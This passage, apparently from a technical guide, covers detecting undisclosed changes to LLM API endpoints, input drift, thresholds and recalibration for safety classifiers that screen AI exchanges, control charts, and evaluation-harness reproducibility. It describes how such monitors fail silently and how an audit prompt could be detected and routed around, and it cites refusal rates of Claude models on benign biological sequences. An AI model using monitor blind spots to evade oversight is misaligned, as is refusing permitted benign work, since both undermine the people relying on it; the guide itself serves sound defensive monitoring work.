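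A two-sample test on text compares the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. They then score how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. If the endpoint hasn't changed, an answer from it should resemble a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other. Their measure of distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

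MMD = (mean similarity within the reference) + (mean similarity within the endpoint) − 2 × (mean similarity between them)

Suppose answers from the same system match at 30 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different systems match at only 25. The distance between the two systems is then 30 + 30 − (2 × 25) = 10. It would be zero if the systems were identical.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the share of real changes it detected) of 77.4% for quantization and watermarking. In watermarking, a provider subtly alters word choice so that it can later recognise its own text. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

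Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded that company. The researchers disclose this and say that Together AI did not see the results before publication.

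A related test needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. According to *DiFR* (2025), it checks how the tokens in that answer rank among a reference model's answers, typically 100 of them. But the tester has to run the reference model locally, so the test can't be used on models with secret weights.

The third method, log-probability tracking, monitors the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens instead of the answer it gives. Some APIs return these probabilities for the most likely tokens as natural logarithms, so a probability of 20% appears as −1.61. Tracking them detects small shifts that would take many sampled answers to notice.

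### Log-probability tracking, step by step

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the letter "x" as its prompt, about the shortest possible, and requests a single token in reply. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point. An auditor sends the prompt ten times to set a reference and ten times later to compare against it. Each reply lists the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. If a token appears in some lists but not in others, the auditor fills each gap with the lowest value in that list, since the missing value can't be higher.

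The next step is to average each token's log-probability over the ten replies in each group. Here is an invented example with three tokens.

| Token | Reference mean | Later mean | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.42 | −0.48 | 0.06 |
| "Hello" | −1.61 | −1.42 | 0.19 |
| "The" | −3.10 | −3.15 | 0.05 |

The test statistic S is the mean of the absolute differences:

S = (0.06 + 0.19 + 0.05)/3 = 0.10

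Taking absolute values prevents a rise in one token's log-probability from cancelling a fall in another's. Whether 0.10 is large depends on how much the log-probabilities vary when nothing has changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, returned values that fluctuated around a steady average for two weeks.

A permutation test measures this variation without assuming that it follows a particular distribution. The auditor pools all 20 replies, shuffles them into two random groups of ten, and recalculates S. The auditor repeats this for a total of 1,000 shuffles. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the S from the real grouping should be typical of the S values from the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S of at least 0.10. If four do, the p-value is 0.004 and the endpoint has probably changed.

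To compare the three methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by adding random noise, removing some of the weights, or fine-tuning the models (training them a little further). They scored each method by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen test of a changed model gives a higher statistic than one of an unchanged model. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

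| | Repeated benchmark | Two-sample test on text | Log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 algebra questions | 25 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.878 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.802 to 0.944 | 0.612 to 0.731 | 0.864 to 0.958 |
| Yearly cost | $332 | $146 | $0.14 |
| Smallest share of weights whose removal it reliably detected | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024, or fewer |

The costs assume one pass through the prompts every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. A full test with ten new replies every hour would cost ten times as much, which is still only $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

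The confidence intervals for the benchmark and for log-probability tracking overlap, so the difference in overall AUC is only weak evidence that tracking is more accurate. It is much clearer that tracking costs less and is better at detecting very small changes. The two-sample test did worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, probably because many of the 290 changes were far smaller than quantization. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which makes very small adjustments to the weights.

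Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers for more than four months, sending each endpoint a request every hour. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. No provider confirmed any specific change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

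The method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and send it to an unchanged copy of the model. A one-token test can't detect a fault that appears only later in a conversation, like the caching bug in Claude Code.

### Endpoints that return no log-probabilities

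*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a method that detects model changes using only the text of replies. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero, a small change to a model rarely alters the output when one token is clearly the most likely, but it can easily do so when the top tokens are nearly tied.

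An auditor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. Rounding noise is enough to make the answers differ. The auditor then samples five border inputs 50 times each to learn the usual mix of answers, and later sends each one three times per test. If a prompt that used to get "A" and "B" equally often now always gets "A", the model has probably changed.

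Three replies to one prompt are not enough to conclude that the model has changed. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers, all three replies will match a quarter of the time. The method therefore averages over the five prompts, and in the field the researchers also required a shift to last at least four days.

On altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. The two-sample test on text scored 0.61 at that price, even at temperature zero, and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. The researchers found at least one border input for about 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

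They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The 2025 study had weaker confirmation for all of its suspected changes. Eight changes is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, against 0.86 in the earlier study, but the studies used different endpoints and detection rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common.

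Wider use of batch-invariant inference could eliminate border inputs, because each prompt would always get the same answer. Switching to it would probably set off an alarm, even if the weights hadn't changed. After the switch, auditors could again check whether answers match exactly.

### False alarms from repeated testing

When tests are cheap, an auditor may run so many that false alarms far outnumber real changes. Testing 189 endpoints every hour means 4,536 tests a day. At the 5% significance level, about 227 of these would raise a false alarm every day even if no endpoint changed. At the rate found in the 2025 study, the same endpoints would have only about one suspected real change every two days.

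One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it when they tested an endpoint on three sets of prompts, requiring a p-value below 0.01/3 on any one set. For 4,536 tests, a significance level of 0.05 becomes 0.000011, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a day to at most 5%.

A permutation test with ten replies in each group can barely reach so small a p-value. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 replies into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups leaves S unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. The test would detect a change only if the observed grouping were more extreme than all the others. An auditor who applies this correction needs more replies per test and far more than 1,000 shuffles.

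Retesting is often more practical. If the auditor collects fresh replies from each of the 227 flagged endpoints and tests them at the 0.1% level, about one false alarm remains every four days. The second round must use new replies, because retesting the same ones would mostly repeat the same error. Retesting can miss a fault that ends before the second round, so a firm worried about brief faults should retest immediately.

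Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule for their 189 endpoints. Every hour they compared the last 24 replies with the 24 before them, so each group covered a full day of busy and quiet periods. They reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule should produce few false alarms, but it is much less sensitive than the method was in the laboratory, so the 37 suspected changes probably leave out many smaller ones.

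The figure of 227 false alarms also assumes that the test's true false-alarm rate is 5%. If an auditor collects all the reference replies at night and all the later ones at noon, differences in server load alone could push the rate above 5%. An A/A test of the monitoring procedure would reveal this problem.

### Changes in the inputs

All of these tests use fixed prompts, so they can't detect a change in what users ask. To detect that, an operator has to compare recent live requests with those from a reference period. The usual approach is to group the requests by a property such as topic, language or length, and compare each group's share of requests in the two periods.

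The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, combines the differences into one number. If category i made up a share pᵢ of requests in the reference period and makes up qᵢ now, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The two factors in each term have the same sign, so every change adds to the total. Analysts conventionally treat a value below 0.1 as stable.

Suppose questions about flood claims grow from 5% to 10% of the insurance firm's traffic and all other topics shrink in proportion. Flood questions contribute 0.05 × ln(2), or 0.0347, to the PSI. The other topics together contribute −0.05 × ln(0.90/0.95), or 0.0027. The PSI is 0.037, well below the customary alert level, although the share of flood questions has doubled. Flood questions would have to reach about 14% of traffic before the PSI passed 0.1.

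If the tool answers 95% of other questions correctly but only 60% of flood questions, a rise in flood questions from 5% to 10% of requests lowers its overall accuracy from 93.25% to 91.5%. In 100,000 requests, the number of wrong answers rises from 6,750 to 8,500. An operator can catch the shift by tracking each important topic separately. With 10,000 requests in each period, the rise is more than 13 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tracking many topics brings back the multiple-testing problem, which the same corrections can reduce.

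With small samples, the PSI has the opposite problem. If nothing has changed, its average value is roughly

(k − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

where k is the number of categories and n and m are the numbers of requests in the two periods. With 20 topics and 200 requests in each period, that is 19 × 0.01, or 0.19. The index would usually exceed 0.1 by chance alone. A fixed alert level therefore makes little sense without a fixed sample size.

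The formula also fails when a category is empty in either period, because it requires dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Operators usually merge rare categories or add a small count to every category. Merging can hide a new topic, so it makes sense to list requests that fit no existing category and have someone read a sample of them.

If a language model sorts requests by topic, an update to that model can change each topic's share of requests even when users keep asking the same questions. The firm should keep a sample of the original requests and sort them again after every update. The correct answers to users' questions can also change without affecting the population stability index (PSI).

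### Whether a change does harm

None of these tests shows whether a change is harmful. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with the difference in accuracy on the HumanEval coding test. Distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but had similar scores, often because both got fewer than 10% of the tasks right but failed in different ways.

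One of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 study was at the hosting company Chutes. The token names changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. An important bug fix could have triggered the same alert. But a provider could loosen a safety classifier without affecting the reply to the letter "x".

If an alarm recurs on a retest, the firm should check the provider's changelog and run its regression set, comparing each task's result with its result in the evaluation used to approve the model. This is possible only if the firm kept the result for every task. If the inputs have shifted, the firm should grade the model's responses to a sample of recent requests on the topics that have become more common.

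## Setting monitoring thresholds and recalibrating them

Like the drift tests, a monitor can produce far more false alarms than real ones. The best threshold depends on the consequences of the monitor's errors and on how its scores are distributed, and both can change after the operator sets the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a provider handles one million exchanges a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags nine harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only one alert in 112 is real, although the monitor is quite good. A flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by 900 (0.9/0.001), but those odds start at about 1 to 100,000. At six minutes per alert, review takes 101 hours a day, full-time work for 13 people.

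To find the best threshold t, let H and B be the daily numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, and let D and F be the detection and false-positive rates at t. Each miss costs m, each review costs r, and each false alert costs a further a, for example because it delays a customer. The daily cost is

C(t) = H(1 − D)m + HDr + BF(r + a)

Raising the threshold slightly lets more harmful exchanges through and removes some false alerts. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

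f₁(t)/f₀(t) = B(r + a)/(H(m − r))

Here f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the score distributions for harmful and harmless exchanges. Suppose that both are normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of one, and that harmless scores average 0 and harmful scores average μ. The equation then becomes

t = μ/2 + (1/μ) ln[B(r + a)/(H(m − r))]

With μ = 4.37, a threshold of 3.09 lets the monitor catch 90% of harmful exchanges while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. This threshold minimizes total cost if missing a harmful exchange costs about 1,900 times as much as a false alert. If a false alert costs $5 in review time, a miss would have to cost about $9,600.

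If a miss actually costs $100,000, the best threshold is 2.55. Detection rises to 96.5% and false alerts to about 5,300 a day. The total cost falls from about $105,000 a day to $61,000, but reviewing the alerts now takes 67 people.

Few operators can estimate the cost of a miss to within a factor of ten. The threshold depends on the logarithm of that cost, so a tenfold error moves the threshold by only about 0.5. The number of reviewers needed changes much more, as the example shows. Real scores are rarely normally distributed, especially in the far tail where the threshold sits, so an operator should use the observed distribution of scores and treat the formula as a rough guide.

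Adding a second classifier can reduce false alerts without a matching loss of detection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small screening classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a final classifier roughly three times its size. The screening classifier can have many false positives because it never triggers a refusal on its own. It still accounts for about 77% of the system's computation because it processes all the traffic.

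Anthropic chose the screening threshold so that the screening classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests. It chose the final threshold so that the final classifier, run alone, flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The screening classifier needs at least as much maintenance as the final one, because a harmful exchange that it wrongly passes never reaches the final classifier and would not show up in that classifier's error rates.

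### Published error rates

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's previous classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. A newer cascade flagged 0.05% in shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. On a million exchanges a day, that is 500 flags instead of 3,800. These rates include correct flags, but harmful exchanges are normally so rare that the false-positive rate must be close to the flag rate. Neither figure shows how well the classifiers catch harmful exchanges, because a classifier that had stopped working would flag nothing.

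Error rates also vary widely with what users ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the previous system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. A chemistry department would therefore see a much higher false-positive rate than a school using the same classifier and threshold. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates on these questions at the same level of robustness, so newer systems may do better.

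Because false-alert rates differ by subject, a change in users can look like a fault in the classifier. If 1,000 of the million daily exchanges resembled the GPQA questions, the previous system would wrongly flag about 260 of them; if 10,000 did, it would wrongly flag about 2,600. An operator who tracks false alerts by subject can tell such a change apart from a general rise in scores.

Some monitors are general-purpose language models, which may decline to judge a case. *BioFirewall* (2026) includes a test of three Claude models on both toxin and benign biological sequences.

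| Model | Refused to engage with toxins | Refused to engage with benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A refusal from Opus 4.8 is much better evidence of a toxin than one from Sonnet 5, but neither proves that the model examined the sequence. Analysts can exclude refusals or count them as detections, and in this test the choice changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. An operator has to choose one rule before comparing versions. If refusals count as detections, an update that only makes a model more cautious will appear to improve its detection rate. Logging refusals as a separate outcome avoids this problem.

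### A noticeable failure and a silent one

In the example of a million exchanges, suppose that the scores of harmless exchanges rise by 0.3, perhaps because more users ask technical questions. If the threshold stays at 3.09, the false-positive rate rises to 0.264%, and false alerts increase from 1,000 a day to about 2,640. Thirteen reviewers fall behind by about 1,600 alerts a day and will probably report the backlog within the week.

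Suppose instead that harmful scores fall by 0.5. Detection drops from 90% to 78%, and misses rise from 1.0 to 2.2 a day. Total alerts fall only from 1,009 to 1,008 a day. Chance alone makes the daily count vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,009), so no one could detect the change from that count. Over a year, about 430 more harmful exchanges would get through.

Several ordinary events could lower the scores of harmful exchanges. A new classifier version might give the same exchanges lower scores, or people might start making a kind of harmful request that was rare in the classifier's training data. A classifier that reads the main model's answers can also lose calibration when that model changes, because the new model may phrase the same harmful content differently. A threshold is therefore valid only for a particular pair of model and classifier.

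Counting only the alerts that reviewers confirm as harmful would help a little. The 30-day count would fall from about 270 to 235, a drop of roughly twice its chance variation. But the same drop could also occur because people made fewer harmful requests.

The frequency of silent failures is difficult to estimate. In *Evaluation Blindness*, a study from August 2026, the independent researcher Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public records such as court documents and company postmortems. Bajaj classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Infrastructure failures took a median of 2 hours to detect, and failures of the evaluation system itself took 30 days.

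The 53% figure deserves little weight. It comes from only 36 incidents, so its 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 69% even if they were a random sample. They aren't, because severe cases reach the courts more often than mild ones, a fault that a monitor catches in minutes may never become public, and a fault that nobody has noticed can't be in the data. One of the sources also concerns the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which is not an AI system.

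Bajaj also labelled all the incidents alone. A second engineer, whose paper the study cites, checked 20 incidents and agreed on the type of failure in all of them, but did not check whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents were evaluation failures, which are silent by the study's definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 incidents, or 45%, were silent. The study is good evidence that silent failures happen in many kinds of system, but not of how often they happen.

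### Alert quotas and detection targets

Many teams set a threshold based on the number of alerts they can review. Under a fixed quota, the software adjusts the threshold so that about 1,000 exchanges a day raise an alert. Under a fixed detection target, the operator instead adjusts the threshold to keep detection at 90% and accepts however many alerts that produces. The table applies both rules to the example and compares them with leaving the threshold unchanged.

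| Change | Threshold left at 3.09 | Quota of 1,000 alerts | Detection target of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 false alerts, 90% detected | 1,000, 90% | 1,000, 90% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.3 | 2,640, 90% | 1,000, 84% | 2,640, 90% |
| Harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 1,000, 78% | 1,000, 78% | 4,800, 90% |
| Traffic doubles | 2,000, 90% | 1,000, 86% | 2,000, 90% |

A quota keeps the workload predictable, but it hides a failure that would otherwise be noticeable. When harmless scores rise by 0.3, the software raises the threshold from 3.09 to 3.39 and detection falls to 84%, while the queue looks the same. Even growth in the number of users lowers detection. A team with a quota should at least record the threshold every day, since a steady rise is the only visible sign of this loss.

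A detection target keeps the level of protection constant, so drift shows up as extra review work. But the operator has to know the detection rate, which requires regular tests with known harmful cases. The target can also require more reviewers than the operator has. If 4,800 alerts arrive and staff can read only 1,000, the actual detection rate depends on which ones they read.

For a safeguard, it is probably better to set the threshold to meet a detection target and use a review quota as a temporary limit. When alerts exceed the quota, reviewers should read the highest-scoring ones first, and someone with authority to add staff or restrict the service should record how many went unread.

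An operator could also start from an acceptable failure rate. Bajaj proposes "failure budgets", which allow one weighted failure per 1,000 requests for decisions such as credit approval and five for customer-facing tools, with a critical failure counting as three. These budgets are far too loose for rare, severe harms. If the monitor in the example were switched off, ten critical failures in a million exchanges would be 0.03 weighted failures per 1,000, well within even the strictest budget. The paper's worked example also wrongly lists a credit tool as having used 50% of its budget, when the formula gives 5%.

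### Planted cases, fresh labels and heartbeat checks

Planted test cases are known harmful exchanges that the operator sends through the live system to measure how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90% of 200 planted cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2 percentage points. A fall to 78% would be nearly six standard errors and easy to detect, but a fall to 88% would be only about one and could easily be due to chance.

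Factories have a standard way to decide how many items to inspect. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains how to calculate the sample size and the largest acceptable number of defects from the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one. For a monitor, a defect is a missed case. Suppose the provider wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the monitor still misses 10% of cases, and at most a 10% chance of overlooking a rise to 22%. Then 78 cases are enough, and the provider should investigate if the monitor misses 13 or more. If it uses 200 cases and investigates at 30 or more misses, the risks fall to about 2% and less than 1%.

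These calculations assume 200 independent cases, not 200 rewordings of the same ten requests. The cases should enter the system at the same point as users' requests, so that a routing fault or a bad screening classifier affects them too. Any tools they trigger must be unable to take real actions. The provider also has to keep the cases out of the classifier's training data, since a classifier that has memorised them will pass regardless of its accuracy on other requests.

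Planting cases in the review queue can test the reviewers as well as the software. People who see 111 false alerts for each real one may start to dismiss them all. If reviewers aren't told that a case was planted until they have judged it, the provider can estimate how often they wrongly close real alerts. Planting 200 cases a month adds less than 1% to the number of alerts.

Planted cases, like the fixed prompts in drift tests, can't reveal a change in what users ask for. A monitor could still catch 90% of last year's cases while catching only 78% of this year's. The provider therefore needs fresh labelled samples, but randomly sampling traffic is an impractical way to find harmful exchanges. If the monitor misses one a day among nearly a million unflagged exchanges, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those exchanges every day would find a miss about once in three years.

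Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient. In the example, about 5,200 harmless exchanges and 0.7 harmful ones score between 2.5 and 3.09 each day. Reading 1,000 exchanges a day from this band would find about four harmful cases a month, or about eight if harmful scores had fallen by 0.5. This would take 30,000 reviews a month, provide only weak evidence, and still miss harmful exchanges with very low scores. User complaints, incident reports and new cases written by subject experts are better sources of test material. Confirmed alerts are useful for retraining but not for measuring what share of harmful exchanges the monitor catches, because they include only the ones it caught.

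A heartbeat check tests whether the monitor is running at all. Every few minutes, the software sends an obviously harmful test case and confirms that an alert reaches the right queue. This catches hidden failures that would otherwise last until the next periodic inspection. The check is most valuable for monitors that rarely raise alerts. If a monitor that normally raises 42 alerts an hour raises none for an hour, it has clearly failed, but one that averages one alert a week will be silent for two weeks about 14% of the time even when it works.

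The provider should also compare the number of exchanges the monitor scored with the number the system served. If a new server pool bypasses the monitor and carries 5% of traffic, alerts fall by about 50 a day, which could easily be chance, but the two daily totals differ by 50,000. Neither this comparison nor a heartbeat can detect a loss of calibration. For example, an obvious test case used as a heartbeat will still raise an alert if its score falls from 8 to 7.5.

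### Recalibrating after an update

An update to the classifier or the main model can move every score at once, so the provider should recalibrate before the new version goes live. The provider first runs the old and new versions on the same recent traffic, with the new one in shadow mode. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 exchanges should contain about 100 above the threshold, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% of its value, or 0.01 percentage points. This step needs hardly any labels, because only about one exchange in the sample is harmful.

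The provider then runs both versions on the labelled harmful cases and chooses a threshold for the new version that meets the detection target. It should compare the versions with each at its own threshold. If the new version's false-positive rate is higher, the update has made the monitor worse at separating harmful cases from benign ones, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

The provider should repeat the comparison for each important subject and language, and keep the test data with the new manifest so that someone can later repeat the calculation.

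Small changes need the same treatment if they affect the text the monitor reads. For example, a new line in the system prompt that makes answers much shorter gives an output classifier less text to classify. The provider could run the planted cases after every such change and recalibrate fully only if the results change.

### Control charts

Between updates, an operator has to separate gradual drift from ordinary variation. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart proposed plotting a measurement over time with limits at

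μ ± 3σ

where μ is the normal average and σ is the standard deviation of the plotted values. A point outside the limits calls for an investigation. If alerts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, σ is the square root of the average. The limits for 1,009 alerts a day are then 914 and 1,104, and a jump to 2,640 would trigger an alarm on the first day. Real alert counts usually vary more than this because traffic depends on the day of the week, so it is safer to estimate σ from past data.

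The average run length is the average number of points before the chart raises an alarm. It equals 1/p, where p is the chance that a point falls outside the limits. For normally distributed values, when the process has not changed, p is 0.0027 and the average run length is about 370. A chart that plots one point a day therefore gives about one false alarm a year, and 20 such charts together give one every 18 or 19 days.

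Users can make the chart more sensitive by adding the Western Electric rules. These also raise an alarm when two of the last three points are beyond 2σ on the same side of the average, four of the last five are beyond 1σ on the same side, or eight in a row are on the same side. According to NIST, adding these rules increases the frequency of false alarms from one every 371 points on average to one about every 92.

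Shewhart charts work badly for rare events. In an example from NIST, a count averages 0.8 and has an upper limit of 3.48. The chance of exceeding that limit is 0.9%, against 0.1% for a normal distribution. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart can't detect a count that is too low. The same is true of any count that averages nine or less, including the example of nine confirmed harmful exchanges a day. A chart of those exchanges would give no signal if the monitor stopped working and the count fell to zero.

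Weekly totals of confirmed alerts average 63, with a standard deviation of about 8. The fall in detection from 90% to 78% lowers the average to 55, a shift of about 1σ. According to *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from the statistics software company JMP, a Shewhart chart takes an average of 44 points to detect a 1σ shift, which is 44 weeks here. A CUSUM chart takes about 10 weeks.

CUSUM stands for cumulative sum. The chart adds up small departures from the average, so that a run of slightly low results eventually triggers an alarm even though no single result would. To look for a fall, the operator converts each result xᵢ to standard units, zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ, and updates a running total:

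Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ − k)

The total starts at zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit h. A similar total with +zᵢ detects rises. The allowance k makes the total drift back towards zero when nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in the course slides *Statistical Process Control*, advises setting k to half the shift that matters, so 0.5 is the usual choice for a shift of 1σ. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, a chart that covers both directions averages about 370 points between false alarms, the same as a Shewhart chart, though in a simulation by SigmaXL, another software company, half of the false alarms arrived within 255 points.

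The run lengths below assume independent, normally distributed results. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

| Shift in the average | Shewhart chart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 4.77 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 35 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.5 |

These values are consistent with NIST's advice that CUSUM charts are better at detecting shifts of 2σ or less. The Shewhart chart detects sudden large faults slightly faster and is much easier to explain, so many operators would benefit from running both.

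Suppose the provider sends 200 planted cases a week and the normal detection rate is 90%, with a standard error of 2.12 points. The detection rate then falls slightly.

| Week | Cases detected | Detection rate | z | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 88.5% | −0.71 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 174 | 87.0% | −1.41 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 176 | 88.0% | −0.94 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 173 | 86.5% | −1.65 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 177 | 88.5% | −0.71 | 2.92 |
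| 6 | 175 | 87.5% | −1.18 | 3.60 |
| 7 | 174 | 87.0% | −1.41 | 4.51 |
| 8 | 176 | 88.0% | −0.94 | 4.96 |

The CUSUM total passes 4.77 in week 8, while every result stays well above the Shewhart chart's lower limit of 83.6%. The Western Electric rule about eight points in a row would also trigger an alarm in week 8. According to JMP, a Shewhart chart with such rules added can detect a 1σ shift about as quickly as a CUSUM chart, but it produces many more false alarms.

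Control charts need maintenance, which *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* treats as one of the four phases of using them. NIST quotes Shewhart's advice to collect at least 25 samples of four measurements each under stable conditions before concluding that a process is in control. After that, NIST recommends changing the limits only for a compelling reason, such as a major change in the process or at least 30 new points with no known change to it. An operator who recalculates the limits every week from the latest data will gradually accept drift as normal. A new classifier version is a major change, so it should have a new chart.

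NIST also distinguishes control limits, which show whether a process is consistent, from specification limits, which show whether its output is good enough. A monitor that detects 60% of planted cases every week is consistent and will always stay within its control limits, so the provider also has to compare the detection rate with its target.

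## Keeping an evaluation harness reproducible

Release gates and detection targets work only if the evaluation harness measures the same way each time. But a harness is software with its own settings and host machines, so it can drift like the system it tests.

### The harness's configuration items

The harness needs its own manifest that records a version or value for each item below. A container image is the packaged set of files and programs that each test run starts from, and an answer parser is the code that finds the final answer in a model's output.

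| Item | How it goes stale | How that shows in results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | A library update rewords the instructions | Small shifts, or more answers in the wrong format |
| Scaffold | An update changes the tools, memory or turn limit, or the product moves to a newer scaffold | Large shifts that differ between models |
| Tool versions | A package updates itself or stops working | Tasks that use the tool fail together |
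| Container image | Someone rebuilds it with newer programs, or keeps a copy that lacks a fix | Agents can't reproduce the bug they should repair, or find its solution in the files |
| CPU and memory limits | The harness moves to another host, or newer agents need more memory | Killed runs, mostly on heavy tasks |
| Time limits | The model thinks for longer, or its API slows down | More unfinished runs, especially at busy hours |
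| Network access | Solutions appear online, or a firewall rule changes | Near-copies of published solutions, or failed installations |
| Answer parser | A new model formats its answers differently | Correct answers count as wrong |
| Grader model | Its provider updates or retires it | Old answers get new grades |
| Number of runs | The team cuts runs to save money, or starts reporting the best one | Noisier scores, or higher ones without any improvement |

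Even simple tests have no standard settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library worded the instructions differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, but a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, so the comparison was too small to rule out a real effect of a few points.

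The scaffold can have a large effect on a model's score. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix 500 real bugs in public Python projects, using the projects' own tests to check the fixes. According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The manifest should also record how requests reach the model. In Epoch AI's tests of open-weight models, the choice of API provider had the largest effect. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. When requests for gpt-oss went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning-effort setting was lost, so all three levels performed the same. A harness that logged only the settings it sent would have recorded three configurations when there was only one.

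### Anthropic's test of six resource settings

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents technical tasks at a command line, such as building a program from its source code, and recommends how much processing power and memory to provide for each. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran the benchmark on its own cluster, the scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

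The discrepancy came from how the cluster enforced the recommended amounts. It guaranteed each container its recommended memory and killed the container as soon as it used more, whereas the leaderboard's host let containers go over for a while.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1x) to no limit. The infrastructure error rate fell at every step, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at 1x (p < 0.01).

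Two effects produced that difference. Between 1x and 3x, the success rate stayed within noise (p = 0.40) because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. From 3x to no limit, errors fell by a further 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, about 2 points of that rise must have come from runs that would not have crashed at 3x.

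In those runs, the agents used the extra memory for methods that the recommended amount ruled out, such as installing large packages. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which AI model looks better.

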